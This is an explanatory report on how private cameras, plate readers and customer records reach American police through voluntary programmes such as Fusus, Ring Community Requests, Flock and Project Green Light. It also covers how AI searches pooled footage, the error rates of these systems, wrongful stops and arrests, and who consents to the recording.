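# How voluntary private participation expands state monitoring powers built on AI

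## How private cameras and records reach the police

Police and other public agencies now observe a good deal of daily life through cameras, number-plate readers and customer records that households, shops, residents' associations, schools and companies own and choose to share. Software, increasingly built on artificial intelligence (AI), combines the shared material so that officers can search it in one place. Officials usually present these programmes as community partnerships. Most of the well-documented ones are American.

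In December 2025 the sheriff of Monroe County, New York, which includes the city of Rochester, opened a real-time crime centre, a police control room where software brings many feeds and databases into one view. About a dozen deputies and analysts work there full time. Cleveland (2026), in *Monroe County sheriff’s crime center taps outside cameras. It won’t say whose*, reported that the centre takes live video from the sheriff's own cameras and from those of towns, fire departments, school districts and private businesses that agree to link them. Once a shop owner agrees, staff in the control room can call up live video of the pavement outside the shop and anyone walking along it. The county legislature approved the centre's lease 29 to 0 in December 2023, but the shop's camera is added because its owner volunteers it, without a judge or legislator weighing the case for watching that street.

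The shop owner is a contributor, meaning a household, business or association that chooses to share its cameras or data with the state. The passer-by is a recorded person, meaning anyone a contributed sensor or record captures, with or without their agreement.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police therefore need a warrant, a judge's written permission, for many searches. The judge grants it only on sworn evidence that the search will probably turn up proof of a crime. Police generally do not go to a judge when the owner of footage offers it to them.

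Private footage and records reach the police by six routes, which differ widely in how much the police get and who can stop the sharing.

### Camera registries

The most limited arrangement is a camera registry, a police list of private cameras and their owners' contact details. It gives the police no video. Owners fill in an online form, and their cameras appear on a map that investigators open when something happens nearby.

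Many American registries run on Fusus, a cloud platform for real-time crime centres that the Monroe County centre also uses. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, bought Fusus in 2024. In *Help Keep Clay County Safe*, the Clay County Sheriff's Office in Florida calls registration "Level 1" of two levels. Signing up takes less than a minute and does not give the office a live stream. If a crime nearby makes the footage useful, an investigator emails the owner. The Orlando Police Department makes the same promise in its *Privacy FAQs*, and adds that registration is free and needs no extra hardware, and that only authorised department users can see the full map.

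Camera registries save police time. In *Connect Orange County*, the sheriff's office for the county around Orlando tells residents that registration gives investigators the owner's contact details and makes collecting video more efficient. Without a registry, an officer has to walk the street looking for cameras and knock on doors.

Registering a camera commits the owner to little. The owner can still decline an investigator's request for footage, and police then need a warrant or other legal order to compel it. Owners can also leave the registry, though in Orlando they do so by writing to Fusus, the vendor, rather than to the police department. The record consists of the registry entry and any correspondence that follows. Orlando classes the entries as non-public data, so residents cannot use a public records request to find out which neighbours have registered.

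### Footage requests

A footage request is a police message asking camera owners in an area to send clips related to a stated incident. Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera company, runs the best-known system for sending these requests and has rebuilt it several times.

Police could once send a private message to a Ring owner through a feature called Video Request. Ring replaced that with public posts in Neighbors, its local alerts app, as GearBrain reported at the time. In January 2024, after years of criticism, the company closed the successor tool, Request for Assistance. Agencies could then no longer ask for and receive video inside the app except in emergencies, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell*. Ring announced a partnership with Axon in April 2025. On 4 September it began rolling out Community Requests, a new tool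 for police to request video, across the United States (Ring, 2025).

An officer at a local police or fire department writes a Community Request in Axon Evidence, Axon's store for digital evidence. It must include details of the incident, the date and time window, a map of the area, a contact for the investigator and an investigation code. A company reviewer then checks it. The rules in Ring's *Community Request*, a help page for agencies, exclude posts about vague suspicious activity and descriptions of a suspect that give only race, height, age or sex without two more distinctive features. WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, reported, citing Ring, that Axon reviews the requests, but Ring's page directs complaints about denied posts to Ring's Neighbors moderation team.

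Once the post is live, Ring owners inside the mapped area get a notification and an email. They can search their own recordings by typing a phrase such as "blue sedan", choose clips and upload them directly to Axon Evidence within the next 60 days. They can also ignore the request or switch the notifications off. The agency does not learn who saw the request or who ignored it.

Once a camera owner shares a video with police, the requesting agency controls who sees it. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* states that nobody can retract or delete a shared video, and that the investigator automatically receives the owner's home address and account email with it. An owner who meant only to share footage of a passing car therefore also becomes a witness whom police can identify and locate.

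This route leaves an unusually good record. The request is public and the agency cannot edit or delete it afterwards, so anyone can see that police asked for footage of a particular street on a particular evening, which most of the other routes don't allow. Axon Evidence also logs how and when each clip arrived, but that log covers only collection and doesn't show outsiders what the department does with the video in later years.

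A few willing owners can supply a lot of footage. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, posted a Ring Community Request, and seven neighbours shared 168 videos within hours. According to Ring (2026), one video revealed a witness who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle. This is the company's own account of its product, but the numbers give a fair idea of scale. The seven neighbours also made the decision to share on behalf of everyone who appears in the recordings.

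Ring also tried to let more police agencies request residents' videos. Ring (2025) announced on 16 October that departments using the investigation software of Flock Safety, a maker of networked plate readers, would soon be able to post Community Requests too. Biometric Update's *Ring’s partnership with Flock raises privacy alarms* pointed out that the two companies did not specify whether the videos would pass through Flock's servers. The companies cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026. Ring said that the work would take more time and resources than it had expected, and Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) confirmed that the connection had never launched and that no Ring customer's video had reached Flock. The cancellation came days after a public outcry over a Ring television advertisement, but Fortune (2026) noted that the advertised feature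 was unrelated to Flock and that Ring did not give the advertisement as a reason. Community Requests remains available through Axon.

### Live feed integrations

A live feed integration gives police a standing connection to a private camera, so they can watch it without having to pick an incident and ask each time, as they do with a registry or a request. Fusus sells this as the level above registration.

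The owner buys a small device called a FususCORE and plugs it into the existing camera system. It sends video over an encrypted link to Axon's cloud, where the police control room can open it. Newer versions also analyse the video on site and raise alerts. In the Orlando Police Department's *Camera Integration*, the city invites owners to share all or some of their cameras and to choose their own settings. A school or shop can arrange for the stream to open only when someone there presses a panic button in a phone app. Orlando requires the owner's explicit written permission and assures owners that neither its officers nor Axon can override the settings remotely.

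Contributors can set narrow terms, but an owner who leaves the feed open has consented in advance to every later viewing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy in technology, examined city records on Fusus in May 2023 and found that very few places could produce a policy stating when officers might use live access. It also found that a police department typically paid $50,000 to $150,000 a year, while camera owners could pay hundreds of dollars for the hardware and subscriptions. Those owners were in effect buying equipment for a police system.

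Camera integrations can give police stored footage as well as live video. Verkada, which makes internet-connected security cameras, says its link to Fusus streams both live and historical footage. This matters to contributors who think of integration as help during an emergency, because police with access to stored video can look back at an ordinary day.

In Kent County, Michigan, where the sheriff launched a Fusus network in May 2026, participants can disconnect at any time, according to WGVU's *Kent County police to access private camera feeds for faster emergency response* (2026). The same report states that police need legal process, such as a search warrant, for any other access to the video. A later article, *Homeowners, businesses enroll in Kent County's new security camera program* (Landstra, 2026), describes this requirement a little more loosely, as warrants "when required" for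 video beyond short-term live access.

The records that police keep on linked cameras vary from place to place, and outsiders may see none of them. EFF found that the sheriff in Buncombe County, North Carolina, required officers to log each use and the reason, and audited the logs. When the Monroe County sheriff's office was asked for its agreements with camera owners, it released an unsigned template. It has not disclosed how many cameras it has linked, who owns them or which agencies can log in. An appeal over those records was pending in November 2026. Cleveland also obtained a training slide that told deputies never to mention Fusus or cameras over the radio, and to say "Technology in the area" instead.

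It is also unclear how freely police there may watch through cameras without a specific reason. The sheriff's written policy, issued in October 2024, has a category for "private donor" cameras, whose owners volunteer views of public areas. It also lets staff "proactively operate Public Safety cameras to conduct virtual patrols" without an emergency call. The office blacked out parts of the policy, so it is uncertain whether this covers the donated cameras. An official named Fowler, answering for the office, described the intended use more narrowly, as visible deterrence at places with an identified problem, such as a park where cars had been broken into repeatedly.

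Hinds County, Mississippi, has a more restricted camera network, built around emergency calls. Officials described it in June 2026 as the first countywide network of its kind in the United States. It uses 911 Camera Sharing, a product from the security company Brivo. When someone reports an emergency near a participating camera, a trained 911 dispatcher can open its live view and tell the responding crews what is happening. Dispatchers cannot download footage, change the system or see the camera's login details, and nobody monitors the cameras continuously. In the first phase, 72 solar-powered camera cabinets went up at sites that include eight homeowners' associations, a church, and areas around Jackson State University and the Jackson public schools. Organisations that already own cameras of another make may not have to replace them to join.

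On paper, the Hinds County network is among the most restrained of the live systems. Yet *Hinds County launches first countywide camera safety network* (Mitchell, 2026) reports officials' claims that the cameras had already deterred illegal dumping and supported criminal investigations. The president of the county's board of supervisors also named help with investigations as one of the programme's purposes. A dispatcher who can only watch cannot supply evidence for a case, so investigators presumably get recorded footage another way, perhaps by requesting it from whoever controls the camera. The limits on dispatchers would not apply to footage obtained that way.

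Live camera integration has spread along with the control rooms that receive the feeds. Hundreds of American police departments have a real-time crime centre, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). The same report says Fusus grew from just over 100 law enforcement agencies in 2024 to more than double that, though the later figure comes from Axon. EFF had already counted nearly 150 customer jurisdictions in 2023, which is higher than the 2024 figure; one may count contracts and the other systems in use. Single cities can grow faster than the national total. Atlanta police claimed a combined 8,964 registered and integrated cameras in June 2022, and about a year later the figure on the city's sign-up page was 31,555.

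Kent County's figures are more useful because they list registered and integrated cameras separately, and because reporters looked at who had joined. Around the launch on 26 May 2026, WGRD (2026) found 68 registered cameras and 2,227 integrated ones on the network's website. GRIID's *The Kent County Sheriff’s Office wants businesses and residents to assist* (2026) recorded 182 and 2,229 by 1 June. Registrations had nearly tripled in about a week, while the number of integrated cameras, which supply live feeds, had hardly changed. Landstra reported on 4 June that most of the integrated cameras, by then 2,248, came from 14 of the county's 20 public school districts. The sheriff's answers to residents, which GRIID quotes, rule out direct access to registered cameras. GRIID, a local site critical of the programme, therefore appears mistaken both in treating the live feeds as business cameras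 and in adding the two figures to conclude that the sheriff could access 2,411 more cameras.

A network that invites householders and shops to keep their community safe initially got most of its live video from public bodies. Camera totals of this kind are therefore poor evidence of how many private people have chosen to take part.

### Shared search networks

A live feed shows police the view from one camera, while a shared search network is a vendor's database that lets them search records from many owners' sensors at once. These records are usually of number plates, collected by automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras with software that reads each plate and stores the sighting with its time and place.

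Garrett Langley founded Flock Safety in 2017 out of frustration with theft in Atlanta, his home city. The company first leased its license plate readers to homeowners' associations, the bodies that manage many American housing developments. By 2020, police departments had begun buying subscriptions, as The Week's *Tools of surveillance* recounts. The reader is about the size of a shoebox and sits on a pole some ten feet high. It runs on solar power and sends still pictures of passing cars over the mobile network, so an association can put one at its gate without laying a cable.

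Associations and firms buy plate readers for their own security, but Stanley (2022), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that Flock's business model also "effectively enlists its customers into a giant centralized government surveillance network". A reader at a single gate may show only that a car came home at six, but police who search such a network can combine sightings from dozens of gates, car parks and police poles to establish where the car spent the day.

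Private customers have kept buying Flock's cameras as police sales have grown. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reported that both police departments and private communities were installing them in August 2026. Flock also markets a "Flock Business Network" to companies, describing it as a hub where private organisations work together to solve and prevent crime. The ACLU of South Dakota warned that firms could use such a hub to blacklist people, which could happen before police run any search.

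An association's board can decline to buy or can end the lease, but a driver visiting a friend has no comparable choice. Ending the lease stops new sightings from that gate but does not remove results that police have already copied into a case file. Even customers may misjudge what they have joined. Senator Ron Wyden's office found that most police agencies using Flock take part in National Lookup, which allows searches across jurisdictions, and that many towns may not have realised it let other departments query their local data. Biometric Update reported that Flock disputed Wyden's broader account of its conduct and called misuse "exceedingly rare".

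The main record is a log of searches kept on the police side of the system. A log from Monroe County lists 507 plate searches that users ran through Fusus. They could search plates there because the sheriff's plate-reader data goes into the same software as the donated video, so an officer at one screen can move from a plate sighting to a shop's camera.

Flock has roughly 120,000 cameras in the United States and contracts with around 7,000 police agencies, according to *The surveillance state got creepier* by the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY. The Week gives similar numbers but attributes all the cameras to the police agencies, so it is unclear what share associations and firms pay for. In October 2025 Flock claimed to operate in more than 6,000 communities and perform billions of plate scans a month. WHYY reported that the number of agencies had begun to fall as residents objected, and cited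 the police in Abington, near Philadelphia, who had just ended their contract. But in August 2026 Langley told NPR, for *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, that the company would add seven times as many customers that year as it lost. Both may be right, since a company can lose well-publicised contracts and still grow.

### Privately run networks

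In all the arrangements described so far, police look for evidence themselves or at least ask for it. In a privately run network, a company or non-profit builds and operates the camera system and passes alerts or evidence to police. Project NOLA, a non-profit in New Orleans, is the best-known American example.

The operator chooses where the cameras point, who watches them and what to report to the police. The police file begins only when the operator sends something, such as a clip, a location or a report that a wanted person has just walked by. Most of the record stays with the operator, and the police may never receive footage that the operator judged uninteresting. The operator can refuse to help, and a property owner who hosts a camera can ask for its removal, but neither power much helps a person on the street who does not know who runs the camera.

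Police can also get live access to such a network. In San Francisco, a business improvement district, a body that local property owners fund to look after a commercial area, ran its own cameras. The city obtained live access to them and used it to watch protesters, according to EFF, which brought a lawsuit over this with the ACLU of Northern California. The suit, *Williams v. San Francisco*, argued that the city had broken its own ordinance on surveillance technology. The cameras were installed for the district's purposes, and police needed only the district's agreement to use them for something else.

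### Disclosures that firms initiate

The last route, firm-initiated disclosure, does not require a camera. A company gives customer records to the state on its own initiative, without legal compulsion. The company is the contributor and the customer is a recorded person, even if the customer typed every word of the records.

The US federal statute on stored communications generally bars service providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of their customers' messages. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Because the exception permits disclosure but does not require it, company staff decide whether to share the messages.

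People confide at length in AI chat services, which makes it more pressing for companies to decide what to report to the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its practice in a public statement in August 2025. Its systems flag conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others and send them to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers judge that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

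When a company refers a user's conversation to the police, they receive all or part of an exchange that they did not know existed and could not have described to a judge to get a warrant. The user cannot refuse the particular disclosure, may not hear of it, and cannot undo it by closing the account afterwards. The only records of the referral are the company's internal notes and whatever the police write down, with no court file like the one a warrant leaves for a defence lawyer to examine later.

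Ring's emergency exception is similar to this type, except that the police initiate the request rather than the company. Ring requires a warrant before it will itself give police a customer's footage, but in an emergency it can decide to do so without one. The doorbell's owner could ignore a Community Request for the same clip but has no say in this decision. Biometric Update reported that civil liberties advocates consider the exception open to abuse.

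## What AI does with many pooled feeds

Someone has to find the useful parts of the footage police receive, and for decades that was slow work. Chris Larsen, a technology executive, began paying for street cameras in San Francisco in 2012. By 2020 he had spent nearly $4 million on more than 1,000 of them across 135 city blocks, according to CalMatters (2020). A thousand cameras running all day record 24,000 hours of video, which would take one person, watching one screen at a time, 3,000 eight-hour shifts to view.

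Most footage of this kind therefore goes unwatched. If a driver reports a break-in at a certain corner at about nine, an officer can review that corner's video for that hour. This works when police already know where and when to look. It works poorly for finding out where somebody went next, because the officer has to guess a direction and start again at another camera. It also doesn't help with anything that nobody reported.

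Software removes most of that labour. It processes the pictures as they arrive and stores what it detects as text and numbers, which a computer can search in seconds. The chief technology officer of Motorola Solutions, a large supplier of police equipment, told Fortune (2024) that cameras with built-in analysis cost little more than a basic "dumb camera".

Police platforms also apply this analysis to cameras that other people own. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Fusus can scan its pooled feeds for people wearing certain clothes or carrying a particular bag. *It's not just Flock* (Firstenberg, 2026) argued that AI in these command platforms makes it easy to track a person from the moment they leave home. At least six cities switched from Flock to Axon in the summer of 2026, but this may not have changed much, since both companies now sell plate readers, cameras, drones, 911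 services and real-time crime centres, as Stanley and Yu (2026) noted for the ACLU.

### Reading number plates

A plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, often from behind, and stores the plate number, time and place. San Diego has such cameras on streetlights at 500 locations, and the City of San Diego (2025) states that the record may also include the vehicle's make, model and colour. Flock Safety advertises filters for bumper stickers and roof racks, searches on part of a plate, and "convoy analysis", which looks for vehicles that travel together. A convoy search could presumably return a driver who has no link to a suspect except a shared commute.

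The software also compares each reading with a hot list, which is a watchlist of plates, and alerts officers when one matches.

Flock reports that its cameras detect more than 98% of passing plates, read more than 96% of characters correctly and identify the issuing state correctly more than 97% of the time. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, uses these figures to calculate the accuracy for whole plates. If each of seven characters has a 96% chance of being right, all seven are right about 75% of the time (0.96 to the seventh power). Including the detection and state identification rates lowers the figure to about 71%.

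That calculation assumes that errors in each character are independent. Dirt or glare probably spoils several characters on the same plate and leaves other plates untouched, so the share of fully correct plates should be higher. This may be why Flock has elsewhere claimed that its cameras accurately capture 93% of plates. The company has not explained the difference or published the method behind the first set of figures.

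Independent tests would settle how accurate Flock's cameras are, but they are hard to carry out. IPVM, which tests security equipment, says it repeatedly offered to pay full price for the cameras but could not buy them. Jon Polly, a security consultant, told the trade magazine Security Management that the cameras depend heavily on light and weather and cannot capture fast vehicles accurately. Flock Safety says it withholds low-confidence readings from users, and concedes that some of the readings they do see may be incomplete or inaccurate.

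Small error rates still matter at this scale. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) applies the 93% figure to the 20 billion readings a month that Flock advertises, and estimates that well over a billion of them are inaccurate. The institute is a legal non-profit that represents residents suing two cities over plate readers. Its estimate is probably too high, because some of the missing 7% will be plates that the camera failed to capture, which produce no reading.

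### Matching faces against a watchlist

Face-matching software converts a face in a video frame into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the template of every person on a watchlist. If the similarity score passes a threshold the operator sets, the system sends an alert with the picture, the camera's location and the time. Project NOLA's network in New Orleans sent such alerts to an app on officers' phones. The system stores the alert, and the operator decides whether to keep any data about faces that did not match.

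No single accuracy figure describes such a system, because the operator can trade one kind of error for another. Lowering the match threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers. A longer watchlist makes each stranger more likely to resemble someone on it.

Face matching also works best on clear, front-on photographs such as passport pictures, so laboratory results on these are a best case for street use. Picture quality varies especially widely among contributed cameras, because each owner chose the model and mounted it to suit a doorway or a till. To measure its own error rate, a police department would have to count how many alerts each camera produced and how many were right.

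### Re-identification

Re-identification links sightings of the same person across cameras by clothing, build or other features, without needing a name. Software crops each pedestrian out of the video, describes their appearance in numbers and looks for similar pedestrians on other cameras. Time and distance help narrow the matches, because someone in a red jacket could plausibly reach a camera two streets away in three minutes but not one across the city. The system stores a timeline of where one unnamed person was seen.

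Even if the timeline has no name attached, anyone who can identify the person at one point, for example from a card payment in a shop, can identify them at every other point.

Mistakes are easy to imagine, since many people wear dark coats and some take them off. Mistakes also accumulate along a timeline. If, for illustration, each link between two sightings were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a timeline with ten links would be entirely right only about 60% of the time. It may begin with one person and end with another, and the screen might not show where the change happened.

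### Searching video by a written description

This function lets an officer search video with words, whereas the others need a plate, a face or a figure to start from. An AI model trained on both pictures and text divides the recorded video into short clips and converts each into a list of numbers, so that clips and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. These lists are stored as an index. When someone types a phrase, the model converts it in the same way and returns the clips with the closest numbers. Ring's search tool for camera owners does this on a small scale.

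The technique is no longer confined to police suppliers. According to *SentrySearch*, a teaching page about a video search tool of the same name, the tool works on any MP4 video. Users can build the index with Google's cloud service or with a model on their own computer.

One of the page's sample queries for body-camera footage, "suspect reaching into pocket", illustrates the main weakness of these searches. Nothing visible makes somebody a suspect, so the search will find people reaching into their pockets, most of them presumably for a phone. The search ranks clips by similarity to the query, and unless the operator sets a cut-off, it returns the closest matches even if the event never happened. It can also miss the right clip, and an officer who looks only at the top results will not find out.

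Police can also type a description based only on race or age into a search box, unless the vendor or the department blocks it. Ring prohibits such descriptions in footage requests.

### Orchestra's network in San Francisco

Orchestra, a San Francisco start-up, combines these last two functions in its own camera network. eWeek's *Orchestra's Searchable AI Camera Network Expands in San Francisco Without Clear Oversight* (2026) reported in July that the company was ten months old and had installed more than 100 cameras in neighbourhoods including SoMa, the Tenderloin, North Beach and the Marina. It planned to add 900 more along commercial streets over the next six months. Businesses pay nothing for the street-facing cameras that Orchestra installs on their premises.

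AI turns the cameras' high-definition video into searchable entries about objects, vehicles and incidents. Orchestra says it sells these entries rather than the raw footage. Deep Tech Week's *Orchestra*, a profile of the company, lists governments and enterprises as its main users. They can search and rewind footage by place, time, object or incident and get a timeline that runs across cameras. The profile also says the company serves insurance, transport and commercial property, so a record of people walking past a café could interest buyers whose work has nothing to do with crime.

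Orchestra says it does not use facial recognition, blurs faces, restricts access to raw footage and keeps its cameras out of residential neighbourhoods. It also says the system can identify anonymised people by visible details such as clothing and shoes. Biometric Update's *The surveillance networks cities do not have to buy* concluded that the technology can therefore reconstruct a person's movements without attaching a legal name. Blurring stops customers from recognising faces, but the system can still link sightings of the same person by their clothes.

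Orchestra does not currently work with the San Francisco police, though it says it is taking the steps needed to sell to them. It already has a product for this called Robocop, which monitors the emergency dispatch information that the city publishes. When a high-priority incident appears near one of the cameras, Robocop can pull the relevant footage and package it as an evidence file called Veritas.

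Orchestra was more direct about the police in an undated pitch to investors. It wrote that its network "gives law enforcement the tools to solve every major crime". It also claimed to have solved its first major crime within 48 hours of launch, but did not say which crime or how. The pitch contains no error rate for any of the AI functions. The company was small, having raised $550,000 towards a goal of $2 million at the time of the pitch.

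A business that hosts one of these cameras helps the police only indirectly. It agrees to a free camera, and unless the hosting agreement provides otherwise, Orchestra would decide later whether to supply the police. San Francisco's surveillance ordinance could apply to a formal deal with the department, but the cameras would already be installed by then.

### How many cameras it takes to record a trip

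A network does not need a camera on every street to record most people who cross a city. Suppose that a share p of blocks has a contributed camera and a trip crosses n blocks. The chance that any one block has no camera is 1 − p. The chance that none of the n blocks has one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one camera records the traveller is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of blocks have a camera and a trip crosses 40 blocks, the chance of passing at least one camera is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If a tenth of the contributors then withdraw, the share of blocks with a camera falls to 4.5% and the chance is still about 84%. If half withdraw, it is about 64%. A shop owner who disconnects a camera therefore makes very little difference to somebody crossing town, although the change does matter to people who only use that block.

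Following a person takes at least two sightings, since one only places them at a single spot. The chance of two or more sightings is lower than the chance of at least one, at about 60% when 5% of blocks are covered and 54% after a tenth of contributors leave.

The formula assumes that each camera records everyone who crosses its block, and that cameras are independent, so a camera on one block doesn't change the odds of one on the next. But real cameras cluster, and Larsen's network averaged more than seven per block. San Francisco's police had roughly 300 fixed plate readers by their 2024 report and expected to reach 400. Hoodline (2026) found them concentrated in the eastern neighbourhoods and along major routes.

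Clustering cameras makes the risk of being recorded very unequal. If the same number of covered blocks were all in one district that makes up a tenth of the city, half the blocks there would have a camera. A trip that crosses five blocks of the district would have about a 97% chance of being on video, while a trip that avoids the district would have none. If half of all trips cross those five blocks and the rest avoid the district, the average across the city is about 48%, compared with the 87% that the formula gives for evenly spread cameras.

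However, cameras tend to cluster where people work and shop. The formula may well give too low a figure for a commuter who goes downtown every day, and Orchestra's plan to follow commercial streets would have the same effect. A map of actual cameras and common routes is therefore a better guide than a city's total camera count.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A system that rarely makes a mistake about any one person can still send mostly false alerts, because so few of the people it scans are wanted. For example, a hypothetical network that scans a million faces a day and makes one false match per 100,000 scans would send ten false alerts a day. If five wanted people passed the cameras that day and the software detected four of them, police would receive 14 alerts, of which four, or about 29%, would be right.

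The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If false matches were ten times rarer, there would be one a day, and four of the five alerts would be right. If the error rate stayed the same but 50 wanted people passed and the software detected 40, then 40 of the 50 alerts would be right. The rarer the thing a system looks for, the larger the share of its alerts that are false. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect.

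Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 number plate alerts that Flock sent them in 2023 and 2024 and found that 71% came from misread plates, as Carscoops (2026) reported from records that Business Insider obtained. The other 29% were right, which matches the share in the invented example by coincidence. The software repeatedly read one innocent driver's 9 as an 8 and flagged the car as stolen. In April 2025, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan.

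Flock does not dispute the findings but calls Roseville unusual. The city used older cameras, pointed them at the rear of cars and mounted them higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. This may account for part of Roseville's 71% error rate, so the rate in other cities may be different.

They should not rely on Flock's own figure for alerts either. According to the company's website, nine in every million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, but Security Management could not verify this. Roseville alone had about 1,000 wrong alerts in two years. At nine per million, Flock would have had to send more than 110 million alerts to produce that many. The website's figure probably counts only errors reported to the company, and officers used to misreads may not report each one.

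None of the wrong alerts in Roseville led to a stop or an arrest, because the department requires officers to check the plate themselves before acting.

### Wrongful stops and arrests

Elsewhere, errors involving fixed plate readers have led police to stop, detain or arrest innocent people. The Institute for Justice reviewed press reports and court records and found at least 27 such cases since 2018. Its running list has since grown to 37 entries. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake. The institute thinks its count is too low because no complete database of these errors exists.

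About a third of the cases began with a machine error, usually a single character:

- In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.
- In Morristown, Tennessee, in June 2024, a camera misread the letter O as a zero. Officers held a couple at gunpoint, and their granddaughter, aged three, saw it from inside the car.
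- In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a misread digit led officers to order a couple out of their car at gunpoint. Their six-week-old baby was in the back.

Officers could have caught each of these errors by comparing the plate on the road with the plate in the alert. That check does not help when the camera reads the plate correctly but the hot list is wrong. In Hercules, California, in 2018, officers held the driver of a rental car and his brother at gunpoint because the car was still listed as stolen. Police had already recovered it, but nobody had updated the list.

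The same fault occurred on a larger scale in Los Angeles. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* covered August and September 2025, when the cameras made more than 210.5 million readings. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but later investigation showed that the cars were not stolen. Many of the plates had stayed on a hot list after the owner got the car back, so police risked stopping the lawful owner. The department blamed other police forces and owners for delays in clearing their entries.

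404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treated all 161 mistaken matches as traffic stops, but the passage it quotes from the inspector general refers only to alerts that officers had confirmed. Police recovered 337 stolen cars in the same two months. The often-repeated figure of one false alert in three evidently comes from dividing the 161 mistaken matches by the combined total of 498. The risk to each driver is still serious, because Los Angeles officers often treat a match as a "high-risk" stop, with backup and air support.

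Matching by appearance causes a different problem, because a car can fit the description and still be the wrong one. San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in 2025. They had no plate number, so they searched by Flock's "vehicle signature", which records features such as make, model and colour. They found a red Alfa Romeo, but it was a different car and had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail. The officers needed other evidence, such as where the car had been, because a second look would only have confirmed that it was a red Alfa Romeo.

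A face match can mislead police in the same way. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* described how police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, after software matched an image of the suspect to his photograph. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but they gave more weight to the match than to his alibi. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. According to the complaint, police let the software "stand in for an investigation". CBS News reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

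## Who consents, and who is recorded without being asked

When officials call these programmes voluntary, they usually mean that nobody forced the camera's owner to join. An owner can agree to share footage without agreeing to every later use by police or a vendor, and the people in the footage usually have not consented to being recorded or to how the footage is used.

Suppose a pharmacy links its door camera to a police control room after a burglary. The owner has consented to share the video but may never have considered that police could later run face-matching software on it. A customer collecting a prescription has no say in either the sharing or the face matching.

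The six routes by which private footage and records reach the police differ in how far they obtain the contributor's two consents:

| Route | Contributor's consent to share | Contributor's consent to later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera registry | Police ask again for each clip | None once police have the clip |
| Footage request | Police ask for each incident | None, and the owner cannot retract a clip |
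| Live feed integration | Given once, for all viewing the owner's settings allow | Depends on the written agreement |
| Shared search network | Given once, when the customer joins or turns on sharing | Agencies choose their own searches |
| Privately run network | The operator decides, while a host agrees only to the camera | A host has little say beyond removing the camera |
| Firm-initiated disclosure | The firm decides | The firm has little control after disclosure |

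No one asks the recorded person for consent in any of these routes. The closest substitutes are a sign on the wall or, when a firm discloses its records, the terms a customer accepted when opening the account.

### What Detroit's businesses sign

Detroit's Project Green Light is a live feed programme with public terms. The city and its police department launched it on 1 January 2016 with eight petrol stations. Members mount a green light outside to advertise that police can watch the premises.

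Many owners had good reason to join. Billy Jawad installed the equipment at his petrol station after a robbery that ended in a fatal shooting, according to Metro Times, a Detroit weekly. Another owner told The Arab American News that he used to fear for himself and his employees and called the police "very often". After he joined, he called about once a week, mostly about loitering and shoplifting.

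Under the City of Detroit's *Project Green Light Detroit Agreement*, a participating business pays for everything. It must install at least four high-definition cameras and bright outdoor lighting, store 30 days of video, and buy the internet connection, the signs and the green light. Police and city officials decide where the cameras go. Police can open live and recorded video from every camera at any time, though they have no duty to watch. If officials revise the technical requirements, the business has 30 days to comply at its own expense.

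An owner who signs the Green Light agreement clearly consents to share footage, but the agreement doesn't limit how police may analyse it, how long they may keep it or whom they may give it to. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that Detroit police later used face recognition software on still images from Green Light cameras. In 2019 the mayor, Mike Duggan, said on Twitter that police would not use it on live video, but the agreement contains no such promise. An owner who joined in 2016 to deter robbers could therefore find, three years later, that police were using face recognition on images from the same cameras.

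Owners who object can leave with 30 days' written notice, but their equipment contracts may last longer. Comcast, a cable company, offered members a package for $999.95 up front and $139.75 a month for three years, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Mayor, Comcast, announce Project Green Light more affordable, enrollment soaring*. That comes to about $6,030 before taxes and internet service. An owner who left the police programme after a few months might still owe Comcast the remaining payments.

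### When encouragement becomes pressure

Cheaper equipment seems to have brought in more businesses. Detroit announced the Comcast package in September 2016, along with a lighting rebate from the energy company DTE. Over the next four months, the number of businesses joining each month rose from about five to 15, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Project Green Light celebrates opening of 100th location*. These are the city's figures, and publicity for the programme may account for part of the rise.

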